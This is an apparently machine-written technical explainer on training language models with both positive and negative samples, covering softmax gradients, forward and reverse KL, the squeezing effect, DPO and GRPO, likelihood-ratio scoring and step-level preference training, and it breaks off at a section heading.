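# Training Language Models on Negative as well as Positive Samples with Preference-Style Objectives

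## Background: how language models are trained on sampled answers

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first fit its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to a large body of writing. They then train it to answer questions well, a phase called post-training, and much of this training now uses answers the model itself has written. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a person or a program judges which are good and which are bad, and the developers train the model on the judged answers. Some methods use only the good answers, while others raise the probability of the good answers and lower that of the bad ones. Researchers disagree about how much the bad answers add, and about why they help when they do.

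### A model as a distribution over answers

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the sum of the results. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 3 to all of them changes nothing. The model draws a token, appends it and repeats the procedure, so the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product with one factor per token:

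π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a policy, written π. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is very small for long answers, so practitioners work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum.

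A small example makes the later methods comparable. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers.

| Answer | Verdict | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| B | correct | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | wrong but plausible | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 0.69 |

Each complete answer has one logit, as if it were a single token. Raising e to the logits gives 2, 1, 5 and 2, and dividing these by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The policy has a 30% chance of giving a correct answer, and its most likely answer is wrong.

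Such a policy can be described by its pass@k and its entropy. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For this one prompt the chance is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 0.30 for one sample, 0.76 for four and 0.94 for eight. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and log 4 ≈ 1.39 when all four are equally likely (with natural logarithms, as throughout). For this prompt it is 1.22. Entropy does not depend on the quality of the answers, so a policy that always gives A and one that always gives C both have entropy zero.

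The term "decision boundary" comes from classification, where it separates the cases a classifier assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. For a language model, it means which answers the model scores above which others. In the example, the model starts with C ranked first, A and D tied, and B last, whereas a correct boundary would put A and B above C and D. Accuracy can improve while the boundary stays wrong. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D moved to 0.30, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.15, the model would be right 45% of the time but would still rank C first. Some tests use the ranking directly. In the multiple-choice experiments in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025), the evaluation software compares the likelihood per character that the model gives to each option.

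Supervised fine-tuning is the basic tool for changing these probabilities. The developer supplies a prompt with a desired answer and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss −log π(y | x), which raises the answer's log-likelihood. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is the same loss as in the first phase of training, except that it skips the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write responses and not to predict questions. Fine-tuning on answer A starts from a loss of −log 0.2 = 1.61. Answers B, C and D don't appear in that loss and lose probability only because the total must remain 1.

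### Where the labels come from

A positive sample is an answer that a checker marks correct or a judge prefers, and a negative sample is one that a checker marks incorrect or a judge rejects. In mathematics, the checker is usually a program that compares the final answer with a known solution and returns a reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because it checks only the final answer, it accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number and rejects a long solution in which a single slip changes the result. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, suspect that such rewards are too coarse, especially for negative samples.

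No such program exists for questions of tone, helpfulness or safety, so a human or another language model compares two answers instead. The widely used HH-RLHF dataset pairs each of about 112,000 training prompts with a chosen and a rejected response. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a user wants his girlfriend to cook more. The chosen reply suggests telling her how much he enjoys her cooking, while the rejected one asks whether he has considered "an effort to create more harmonious interactions". The rejected reply contains nothing false; it is only worse than the chosen one, and it might have been chosen if paired with a different reply.

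Comparisons can also train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single score r for an answer. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, models the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 over answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. The trained reward model can label any number of new answers, but it makes its own errors. The one Dong and colleagues used agreed with the recorded choice in 75.48% of validation pairs.

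### Training on the good answers only

Positive-only training, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is a loop:

1. Sample one or more answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a checker or a reward model.
3. Keep the positive samples and delete the rest.
4. Fine-tune on what remains, then return to the first step with the improved policy.

*STaR*, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is an early example of training on sampled answers for reasoning. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning before each answer and was then fine-tuned on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Each round restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the trained model reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a conventionally fine-tuned model thirty times larger. RAFT (Dong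 and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to chat. It samples K responses per prompt, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and continues training the current model on the kept responses rather than restarting from the original.

The loop's exact target is the old policy restricted to its correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives this from Bayes' rule. In the example, the target gives A a probability of 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, B 0.33, and C and D zero. With unlimited samples and a perfectly flexible model, one round would reach the target. Real rounds move only part of the way because they use a handful of samples and a network that shares its parameters across all prompts.

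Deleting incorrect samples in the third step discards much of the data. On average, seven of every ten samples for this prompt are lost, and with four samples per round there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none is correct and the prompt contributes nothing. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stopped solving new problems because the failures gave it no training signal, so they showed the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. The loop also discards the pattern of the errors. The filtered data for the example would look the same if the model gave C a probability of 0.01 and D 0.69, although a plausible mistake and a silly one presumably call for different corrections. Training only on correct samples also narrows the range of answers the model produces. Xiong and colleagues found that training on positive samples alone improved faster than GRPO, a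 reinforcement method that trains on both kinds of answer, during roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations, but it drove entropy down quickly and GRPO then overtook it.

### An older way of penalising bad text

Researchers were training models to lower the probability of unwanted text before any of these systems existed. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to try to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always took the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attributed the repetition to the likelihood loss itself, partly because it puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, and so on the decision boundary between individual tokens.

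To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues add a second term to the loss. For each unwanted token c, this term is −log(1 − p(c)), where p(c) is the probability the model gives c. It equals 0.69 when p(c) is 0.5 and 0.01 when p(c) is 0.01. In the first variant, the unwanted tokens are those that have already occurred in the passage, apart from the true next token, so no labelling is needed. In the second, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises tokens that fall inside a repeated sequence. This is closer to current practice because the negative samples are the model's own mistakes. Fewer than 1,500 updates with the second variant cut repetition substantially. Welleck and colleagues relate their method to earlier ones such as the structured perceptron of 2002, which also raises the scores of true examples and lowers those of false ones.

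### Forward and reverse KL

Many of the losses that use negative samples start from a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, zero when the two are equal. The most common is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Let p be the target and q the policy in training. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), averages over samples from the target, and reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), averages over samples from the policy. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log q over the training data. This average is the only part of forward KL that depends on the policy, so fine-tuning minimises forward KL to the distribution of the training data.

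The two directions give different results when the policy cannot match the target. For example, a target might assign probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495 to three positions in a row, forming two peaks with a gap between them. If the policy can form only one hump, two options are a flat distribution (1/3 at each position) and a narrow one on the left peak (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

| | Flat policy | Narrow policy |
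|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the flat policy. The target often produces the right-hand position, but the narrow policy gives it almost no probability, so the logarithm of the ratio is large. If the narrow policy gave it exactly zero probability, the divergence would be infinite. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy, which rarely produces the right-hand position and so is barely penalised for missing that peak. The flat policy is penalised for the third of its probability that it leaves in the gap. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the exact value for peaks that do not overlap. A policy that copies one peak of weight w has a reverse KL of −log w, whatever the other peaks contain, so copying the heaviest peak gives the lowest value. With bell curves in place of the three positions, *Importance Weighted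 Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) also obtains one wide curve centred between the peaks under forward KL and one narrow curve on a single peak under reverse KL. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly would have zero divergence in both directions.

Lambert reports experiments in which reinforcement learning preserved a model's old skills better than supervised fine-tuning did. This picture would suggest the opposite, since supervised fine-tuning spreads probability and reinforcement learning settles on one peak. His explanation is that a pretrained model already has many peaks, so reinforcement learning can shift one and leave the others alone, while supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL, moves probability away from old peaks to cover new data. He also summarises work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), which found that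 reinforcement learning limits forgetting because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy, rather than off-policy answers from an older policy or another source. Negative gradients, the parts of an update that lower the probability of negative samples, had no discernible effect on forgetting.

### Reward with a price on moving away

Reinforcement learning on language models usually starts from one objective. The policy should earn a high average reward without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, the frozen model from which training began:

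maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

β sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the initial model. The reward may come from a reward model or a checker, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the form is the same either way. Dong and colleagues explain that the KL term, taken in this direction, suppresses any answer that the initial model would almost never give.

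The best policy has a closed form. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*. Maximising the regularised reward is thus the same as minimising reverse KL to π\*. Control theorists had solutions of this exponential type by 2005 to 2007, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) the language-model literature largely rediscovered them. Solving the formula for r instead of π gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, the expression on which direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds its pairwise loss.

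With a reward of 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, the optimum for the example is:

| Answer | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |

At β = 1 the policy is right more often than not, but the wrong answer C is still more likely than the correct answer B. At β = 0.5 both correct answers are more likely than both wrong ones. A remains twice as likely as B throughout because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. The last column is also the target of positive-only training, so in the ideal limit, a method that discards bad answers and one that uses them can have the same target distribution but approach it differently during training.

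For any β above zero, the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this result as a guarantee against collapse onto a few answers. However, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes policies that concentrate on a single solution as a pervasive problem in reinforcement learning. The guarantee applies to the exact optimum of the full objective, but training only approximates that optimum from samples. Some methods also drop the KL term. Chen and colleagues, for example, omit it, citing studies that found it unnecessary.

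The simplest way to climb towards higher reward is REINFORCE, which moves the parameters θ along the gradient, the direction of steepest increase in average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y) ], with y sampled from π

Each sampled answer contributes the update that fine-tuning on it would make, multiplied by its reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the wrong answers contribute nothing, which is why Zelikman and colleagues describe their filter as an approximate policy gradient. If wrong answers get −1 instead, their updates are reversed, which pushes their probabilities down. This change doubles the expected gradient but leaves its direction the same, because probabilities sum to 1 and the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own samples is therefore zero. Any further difference that the wrong answers make must come from estimating the average with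 few samples, from repeated updates on a batch sampled from an earlier version of the policy, or from a loss with a different form.

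## What lowering one answer's probability does to all the others

A training step uses only a few sampled answers, but it also changes the probabilities of all the other answers, because the total must stay at 1. How this change is divided among the other answers depends on whether the update raises or lowers the sampled answer's probability, and on how likely that answer already was.

### The gradient for one answer

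Write z(k) for the logit of answer k. The softmax gives a sampled answer y the log-likelihood

log π(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp z(k)

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of any answer k. The first term contributes 1 if k is the sampled answer and 0 otherwise. The second contributes −exp z(k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is −π(k). So:

- for the sampled answer, ∂ log π(y) / ∂z(y) = 1 − π(y)
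- for every other answer, ∂ log π(y) / ∂z(k) = −π(k)

An update with step size η that raises the probability of answer y adds η(1 − π(y)) to y's logit and subtracts ηπ(k) from the logit of every other answer k. An update that lowers y's probability reverses the signs, so y's logit falls by η(1 − π(y)) and every other answer's logit rises by η times that answer's current probability.

In the four-answer example, lowering C's probability with η = 1 changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.2, +0.1, −0.5 and +0.2. The table shows the probabilities after this update and two others, each applied separately to the starting policy.

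| | Start | Raise A | Lower C | Lower D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.271 | 0.192 |
| B (correct) | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | 0.500 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.650 |
| D (wrong) | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.271 | 0.071 |
| Total correct | 0.300 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.280 |
| Entropy | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Raising A's probability improves the policy most, but B loses a little probability although it is also correct. Lowering C's probability also improves the policy, even with no correct answer in the batch. D gains exactly as much as A, since the update contains no information about which of the remaining answers is right. Lowering D's probability makes the policy worse. D is wrong and its probability falls by almost two thirds, but C gains more probability than D loses.

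### How the two kinds of update spread probability

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) carried out this analysis token by token to explain why models trained only by penalising wrong solutions had done well on pass@k. Their formulas differentiate a token's probability rather than its logarithm, so each gradient has an extra factor of π(y), but the signs are the same.

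A positive update lowers the logit of every token except the sampled one, including tokens that would have led to other correct solutions. A lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability, however. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, derived the exact rule for small steps while studying on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns from a teacher model's scores for each token. The rule uses a threshold:

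τ = Σ π(k)² − π(y)

When an update raises the probability of y, other answers with probabilities below τ also rise, and those above it fall. When an update lowers y, the reverse happens. For answer A, the threshold is 0.34 − 0.2 = 0.14, so a small step that raises A also raises B slightly and lowers C and D. B ends up below its starting probability only when the step size exceeds about 0.31. But B falls relative to A at any step size. In the table, the odds of A over B go from 2:1 to almost 5:1.

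Repeated updates make this imbalance worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) follows two correct answers through successive GRPO updates. The likelier one appears in more batches and gets more upward updates, so the expected log of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of samples per prompt, it hardly ever appears in a batch and has little chance of recovering. In a test on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, training settled on one correct output even when all outputs started equally likely, and chance determined which one. A negative update cannot separate two equally likely answers that were not sampled, because it adds the same amount to both their logits.

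Zhu and colleagues use the gradient to identify three advantages of negative updates. The first is that the update is small when the model is very confident, because the sampled token's logit falls in proportion to 1 − π(y). If a token has probability 0.99 and its only alternative has 0.01, one step of size 1 on the log-likelihood lowers the 0.99 to 0.9898. With two tokens at 0.5 each, the same step lowers the sampled one to 0.27. This matters because a wrong solution consists largely of ordinary words and valid algebra, and the penalty falls on all of its tokens. The drawback is that the update is just as small when the confident token is a mistake.

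Second, the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so probability moves mostly to tokens that were already likely. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common reward for spreading probability widely. In the example, an entropy bonus would raise B's logit most because B is the least likely answer. That would help here because B is correct, but in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most unlikely ones are nonsense.

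The third advantage is that the updates stop by themselves. Training penalises only wrong answers that the model produces, so it stops penalising a mistake once the model no longer makes it. This depends on sampling new answers from the model during training. If the rejected answers come from a fixed file, training keeps penalising them however unlikely they become, and the negative log-likelihood term has no lower bound.

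### The squeezing effect

Raising the logits of A, B and C in proportion to their probabilities does not divide what D lost among them in those proportions. If it did, the total for correct answers would have risen to 0.35, but it fell to 0.28. The softmax multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its logit change, then divides by the average of these factors, weighted by the old probabilities. An answer gains probability only if its own factor is above that average.

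When the update lowers C, the factors for A, B, C and D are 1.22, 1.11, 0.61 and 1.22. Their probability-weighted average is 0.90, so every answer except C gains probability. When the update lowers D, the factors are 1.22, 1.11, 1.65 and 0.45, and the average is 1.27, so only C gains. C's logit rises most because C is already the most likely answer. C also has the largest weight in the average, so its large factor raises the average above the factors for A and B.

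Lowering one answer's probability changes the probabilities of the others, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that a negative update on a softmax always lowers the penalised answer's probability and raises that of the most likely other answer. The effect on the rest depends on the distribution. If it is flat, they all gain equally. If it has one tall peak, they all fall, and their lost probability also goes to the peak.

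The effect is worst when the penalised answer is already unlikely. Only the penalised answer has a factor below 1, and that factor is weighted in the average by the answer's probability. Suppose there is a fifth answer, E, with a probability of practically zero. Lowering E gives A, B, C and D factors of 1.22, 1.11, 1.65 and 1.22, and E's factor has almost no weight, so the average is 1.42. The correct answers drop from 0.30 to 0.25 and C rises to 0.58, although E had almost no probability to lose. The extra π(y) in the formulas of Zhu and colleagues would shrink this update to almost nothing. But the loss they trained with divides each token's probability by its value under the policy that sampled it, which cancels the π(y) factor at the first update on each batch.

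Ren and Sutherland showed the same pattern in a simple classifier with 50 classes. Penalising the most likely class moved its probability to the other likely classes. Penalising a class with a probability of about 0.00001 instead sharply raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered the probabilities of even its closest competitors. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and attributes the effect to the softmax, since the test involves no language or deep network. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a policy has several dominant answers, most of the probability a penalised one loses goes to the other dominant ones. Whether that helps depends on whether those answers are correct.

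For language models, the evidence comes from DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one, usually using a fixed dataset. Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response during DPO training, including rephrasings of both answers, and found that nearly all of them became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

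They also tried fine-tuning a model on both the rejected and preferred answers before DPO, so that DPO would penalize likely text. This should help only if the rejected answer's starting probability matters. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the model won 47% of comparisons against the usual procedure before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 Haiku as judge, it won 47% and 60%. The extra fine-tuning did not improve the answers by itself, so weaker squeezing is a credible explanation for the later gain.

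*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the negative gradient as a rich-get-richer process that takes probability from rare valid answers and lowers entropy, whereas Zhu and colleagues credit the same gradient with preserving diversity. Both outcomes appear in the example. Lowering C's probability raises entropy from 1.22 to 1.33, and lowering D's cuts it to 1.00. A policy that penalises its own samples will draw C five times for every two draws of D, so entropy should rise overall. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that entropy stayed higher with only negative samples and fell quickly with only positive ones.

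Sampling from the current policy doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a long answer can contain individual tokens that were unlikely when the model drew them. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited exploration they saw in GRPO to squeezing, after pass@128 on a competition mathematics test did not rise steadily during training. Their experiment does not isolate the cause, because GRPO also makes positive updates, and the process Lochab and colleagues describe would narrow the policy too.

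### Similar answers move together

The analysis so far treats each answer's logit as a separate number that training can change freely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this simplification the unconstrained feature model. In a real network, the same parameters produce every logit, so an update on one answer also changes the logits of other answers with similar gradients.

Ren and Sutherland saw the probabilities of similar answers rise and fall together. Fine-tuning on preferred answers at first made the rejected answers more likely too, since both were ordinary English replies to the same question. During DPO, rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although none of the rephrasings were in the training data.

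Penalizing a wrong answer can fail to help the correct answer when the two share most of their reasoning. Suppose the correct answer A and the wrong answer C differ in only one step, so that lowering C reduces A's logit by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.2. A's probability then ends at 0.199, almost where it began, while the probability of D, an unrelated wrong answer, rises to 0.297. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in GRPO: the likelihood of correct answers sometimes barely rose during training, or even fell. The paper connects this to likelihood displacement, the fall in a preferred answer's probability during pairwise training. Reducing the penalty on the tokens responsible improved mathematics results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

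With free logits, a small update always moves the sampled token's probability in the intended direction. Zhang and colleagues found that in a full model this happened only about half the time during their distillation runs. The agreement was close to 100% when they restricted an update to a single token position, and it declined as they added positions. In one batch, a single end-of-text token with a large penalty accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 selected positions had on one another. These figures come from distillation, but its updates have the same form as those of reinforcement learning, a weight times the gradient of a log-likelihood. The three updates in the table therefore describe the effect of one answer, which the effects of other answers in a large batch can outweigh.

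### When a penalty is enough

With free logits and a small step, the rule from Zhang and colleagues yields a condition for a penalty to help. Lowering a wrong answer y raises the total probability of correct answers if

π(y) > Σ π(k)² − (Σ π(c)² / Σ π(c))

where k runs over all answers and c over the correct ones. In the example the right-hand side is 0.34 − 0.05/0.3, or 0.17. C, at 0.5, is far above this. D, at 0.2, is just above it, so a very small penalty on D does help, by less than 0.001, and any single step larger than about 0.23 does harm. Splitting the update into smaller steps doesn't avoid the harm if training keeps penalising D. Four steps of 0.25, with the gradient recalculated each time, leave the correct answers at 0.27, slightly worse than one full step.

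The condition always holds if the most likely answer is the only correct one. If C were the only correct answer, lowering D would take the policy from 50% to 65% correct, and squeezing would help. A penalty alone therefore works when the wrong answer is likely, or when the most likely of the remaining answers is correct. It does little for a correct answer that the model almost never gives, since that answer's logit hardly rises. Zhu and colleagues accordingly describe negative training as refining what a model already knows rather than teaching it new behaviour.

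Sampling from the current policy meets the condition on average. The updates that lower C and D, weighted by 0.5 and 0.2 (the rates at which the policy produces them), together change the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.14, +0.07, −0.15 and −0.06. Raising A and B, weighted by 0.2 and 0.1, gives the same four changes. The two kinds of training differ only in their baseline, a number subtracted from every reward (0 for positive-only training, 1 for negative-only), and a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes. Applied once with a step size of 1, the averaged update raises the share of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.35, because the penalties on C raise that share more than the penalties on D lower it.

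Individual runs can still diverge, because each trains on its own samples. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines that give equally noisy gradients and finds that a low baseline makes a policy more likely to repeat what it just sampled, while a high one makes it more likely to sample something else. The averaging argument does not apply to answers from an older policy or another model, because nothing ensures that the current policy's likely mistakes receive most of the penalties.

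Negative-only training has also been unstable over longer runs. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), two runs weighted towards negative samples used identical settings, but one collapsed after about step 78 while the other stayed fairly stable. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* reports that training on only positive or only negative samples damaged reasoning, and that the benefit Zhu and colleagues found was limited to certain models. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates with penalties alone, but not when they added the positive updates back at a tenth of their usual weight.

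## How bad answers teach a model to tell right from nearly right

The content of a mistake matters as well as its probability. Several experiments suggest that a model learns more from an answer that is almost right than from one that is plainly wrong.

### Two models and a ratio

Hamdan and Yuret isolated the effect of wrong answers by training on them separately. They took Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned two versions of it. The first, the positive head, learned from questions followed by right answers. The second, the negative head, learned from questions followed by wrong answers, using the same ordinary loss, so it became better at producing wrong answers. To decide a multiple-choice question, they score each option y by

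log π₊(y) − log π₋(y)

where π₊ is the positive head and π₋ the negative head, and pick the option with the highest score. They call this likelihood-ratio model Likra.

The four-answer example shows why a ratio can succeed where the positive head fails. Suppose moderate training has moved the two heads as follows.

| Answer | Start | Positive head | Negative head | Positive / negative | Start / negative |
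|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The positive head still ranks C first because the original model favoured C so strongly. Both heads inherit that preference, so it cancels in the division, and both ratios rank the correct answers above the wrong ones. The ratio in the last column does this without any positive training.

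The real test used new questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. For example, table salt is the right answer to a question about which substance is a compound, and salt water is a tempting wrong one. Fine-tuning on right answers alone raised accuracy slowly from 60% to 66%, with each doubling of the data adding less than one point on average. Likra's accuracy rose by nearly 15 points when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, and it ended at 81%. This difference is the basis for the claim that a negative example can be worth ten times as much as a positive one, but the claim applies only between about 64 and 256 examples.

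Replacing the positive head with the untrained original model gave a similar curve, so the wrong answers produced most of the gain. Accuracy peaked when the negative head's score had a weight of 0.9 to 1.0, close to the point where the original model's preferences cancel in the example. The result also held for a smaller Llama model, which scored 55% with positive training and 73% with Likra. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, Mistral's accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so part of that gain may come from the negative head recognising machine-written text.

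Hamdan and Yuret then varied the source of the wrong answers. Some came from the options for the same question, some from other ARC questions, and some from unrelated tests, so the compound question might be paired with "is playing the piano". The near-misses from the same question worked best, but even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to 70%, above positive training alone. This may be because a head trained on unrelated answers learns how common a phrase is regardless of the question, and dividing by the likelihood that head assigns removes the advantage of common phrases.

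Hamdan and Yuret measured the likelihood each head assigned to different answers to the test questions. The positive head made right answers more likely but hardly lowered the likelihood of the most plausible wrong answer. The negative head made wrong answers much more likely and right answers less likely, although its fine-tuning included no right answers. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for the test questions, so they conclude that the original model already had the knowledge and that the negative examples made it usable. The negative head may also have learned the style in which examiners write wrong options, but this is at most part of the explanation, because answers borrowed from other ARC questions have the same style and helped less than near-misses.

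These results do not show that a single model would gain as much from lowering the probability of wrong answers. Likra subtracts one head's score from the other's only when it scores the options, so neither head ever receives a negative gradient. Unrelated text can therefore help Likra, whereas in a single model, lowering the probability of an answer it would almost never give mainly raises the probability of its most likely answer. Likra also only has to rank a few given options. Hamdan and Yuret say that the two heads are hard to use for writing text. One difficulty is that nonsense can get a high score. If the positive head gives some nonsense a probability of one in a billion and the negative head one in a trillion, the ratio is 1,000, far above that of any sensible answer in the table.

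### Bad steps in correct solutions

The ARC answers are short phrases, but a mathematical solution has many steps. Some steps can be bad even when the final answer is right, and training on such solutions teaches the model to repeat the bad steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) started from this problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They collected new problems and solutions from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two strong models of the time, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then sampled solutions from the fine-tuned model and trained on up to four correct ones per problem, which worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it made the model worse.

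In one example from Setlur and colleagues, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. The model adds the gifts correctly, then writes that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. It doesn't use that number and still reaches the right answer, 5, so a checker accepts the solution. To test whether such steps do harm, the researchers inserted steps that usually lead to failure into solutions that still ended correctly. Training on the altered solutions left the model worse than before.

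One remedy is to estimate how much each step contributes. The model writes several continuations from a given point in a solution, and the share that reach the right answer is an estimate of the chance of success from that point. A step's advantage is how much it changes that chance. If 60% of continuations succeed before a step and 10% succeed after it, the step has an advantage of −0.5. A useless step that sometimes confuses the model also has a low advantage, even if the solution containing it recovered.

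Setlur and colleagues used these estimates to choose pairs for DPO. From each failed solution, they took the steps up to and including the first one with the lowest chance of success, and paired this fragment with a correct solution. They also analysed an ideal version in which both answers share every step before the critical one. The shared steps then cancel in the DPO loss, which compares only the two choices at that point. They proved that, if pairs are sampled in a particular way, the ideal version has the same optimum as reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(advantage/β). Most of their experiments used a method that only approximates this version, since its pairs need not share their early steps.

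Setlur and colleagues measured the eightfold efficiency gain in their paper's title by plotting test error against the number of synthetic problems, from about 8,000 to 128,000, for ordinary fine-tuning and for their step-level method. Fine-tuning needed about eight times as many problems to reach the same error as the step-level method. Training on the model's own correct solutions gave a factor of two, so the failures contributed roughly another factor of four. The eightfold figure doesn't include the compute used to sample the continuations.

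Fine-tuning improved slowly with more problems. Error fell roughly as the number of problems to the power −0.15 on GSM8K and −0.05 on MATH, a set of competition problems. At those rates, eight times the data would remove only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Choosing which step to reject mattered more than having failed solutions to train on. Even a tuned version of standard DPO, which paired whole correct solutions with whole failed ones, did no better than fine-tuning. Setlur and colleagues also cut correct solutions at the first step with a low chance of success and used these openings as further negative samples, even though a checker would mark the full solutions correct. This reduced error on MATH at every data size.

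The method depends on sampling to expose the bad step. In a simpler task, a model had to trace a path through a star-shaped graph, where only the first node after the centre is hard to predict. Step-level training helped when it began from a lightly trained model, but had no effect when the model had already memorised the training paths, because its continuations nearly always succeeded and no step looked weak.

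### Wrong reasoning written on purpose

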